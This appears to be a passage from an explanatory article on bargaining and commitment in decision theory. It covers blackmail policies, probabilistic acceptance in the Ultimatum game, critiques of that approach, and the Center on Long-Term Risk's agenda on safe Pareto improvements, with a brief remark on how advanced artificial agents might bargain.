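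DiGiovanni accepts that conditional commitments can keep an agent from overlooking basic contingencies, but argues that agents still have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's. Suppose the Countess has a policy of refusing blackmailers she can deter and paying those she can't. This avoids the worst outcome, but it rewards the Baron for becoming someone she can't deter.

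A reader of *The Blackmail Equation* suggested closing this gap with a condition about the past. The Countess would pay only blackmailers who would threaten even someone certain to refuse, and only if nobody had deliberately made them that way to exploit her exception. This removes the Baron's incentive to make himself that way, if she can find out how he became so. But she is then no longer a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, because she would give different answers to two Barons who pose exactly the same threat but have different pasts.

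### Making unfair demands unprofitable

The Countess doesn't have to choose between always paying and always refusing. Some defenders of FDT propose giving in just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by asking for too much. They illustrate this with the Ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of $10 and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Suppose the second player thinks $5 each is fair, and accepts larger demands with these probabilities:

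| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Demanding player expects | Accepting player expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 |

The first player does best to ask for $5, and can't improve on this by committing early to a larger demand. If the two players disagree slightly about what is fair, and the first sincerely insists on $6, they still reach a deal 83% of the time.

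With the same method, the Countess needs to refuse only occasionally. If she pays 90% of the time, the threat is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 to the Baron, so he does better to keep silent. If he has already committed to the threat, she loses 19 on average, compared with 100 if she always refuses and 10 if she always pays. She must be willing to refuse when the lottery comes out that way, and he must know this before he commits.

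Critics point out that the policy assumes the other side will adapt to it. A player who thinks $6 is fair could adopt a matching policy of punishing anyone with a different idea of fairness, in the hope that the other will adapt instead. An agent's view of which policy is better depends on whether it expects its opponents to adapt, and agents with different priors may disagree about that. They can't simply pool their evidence first, because an agent that fears losing its bargaining position has a reason not to look at the evidence. An open-minded agent, which revises its prior when it thinks of new possibilities, faces the same difficulty if others can exploit the revision.

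More intelligence might help both sides find a fair agreement, but it would also help each find new ways to get a larger share. DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect advanced artificial agents to converge on similar enough ways of bargaining, but still thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. The critics' argument therefore seems to show that coordination isn't guaranteed, but not that failure is likely.

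Another approach is to make failure less harmful. In 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation, published a research agenda on *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off than they would otherwise be. For example, two states that would fight over a province, each with an even chance of winning, could agree to toss a coin for it instead. Each state keeps the same chance of getting the province, and they don't have to agree on who deserves it.

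DiGiovanni finds proposals for reducing the damage from incompatible demands promising, but sees problems with incentives and credibility. The state that loses the coin toss may fight anyway, and if a toss would replace war, both states may demand more. CLR also wants to study what could prevent parties from using such improvements later. For example, a state that has already bound itself to fight for the province can no longer agree to the toss.
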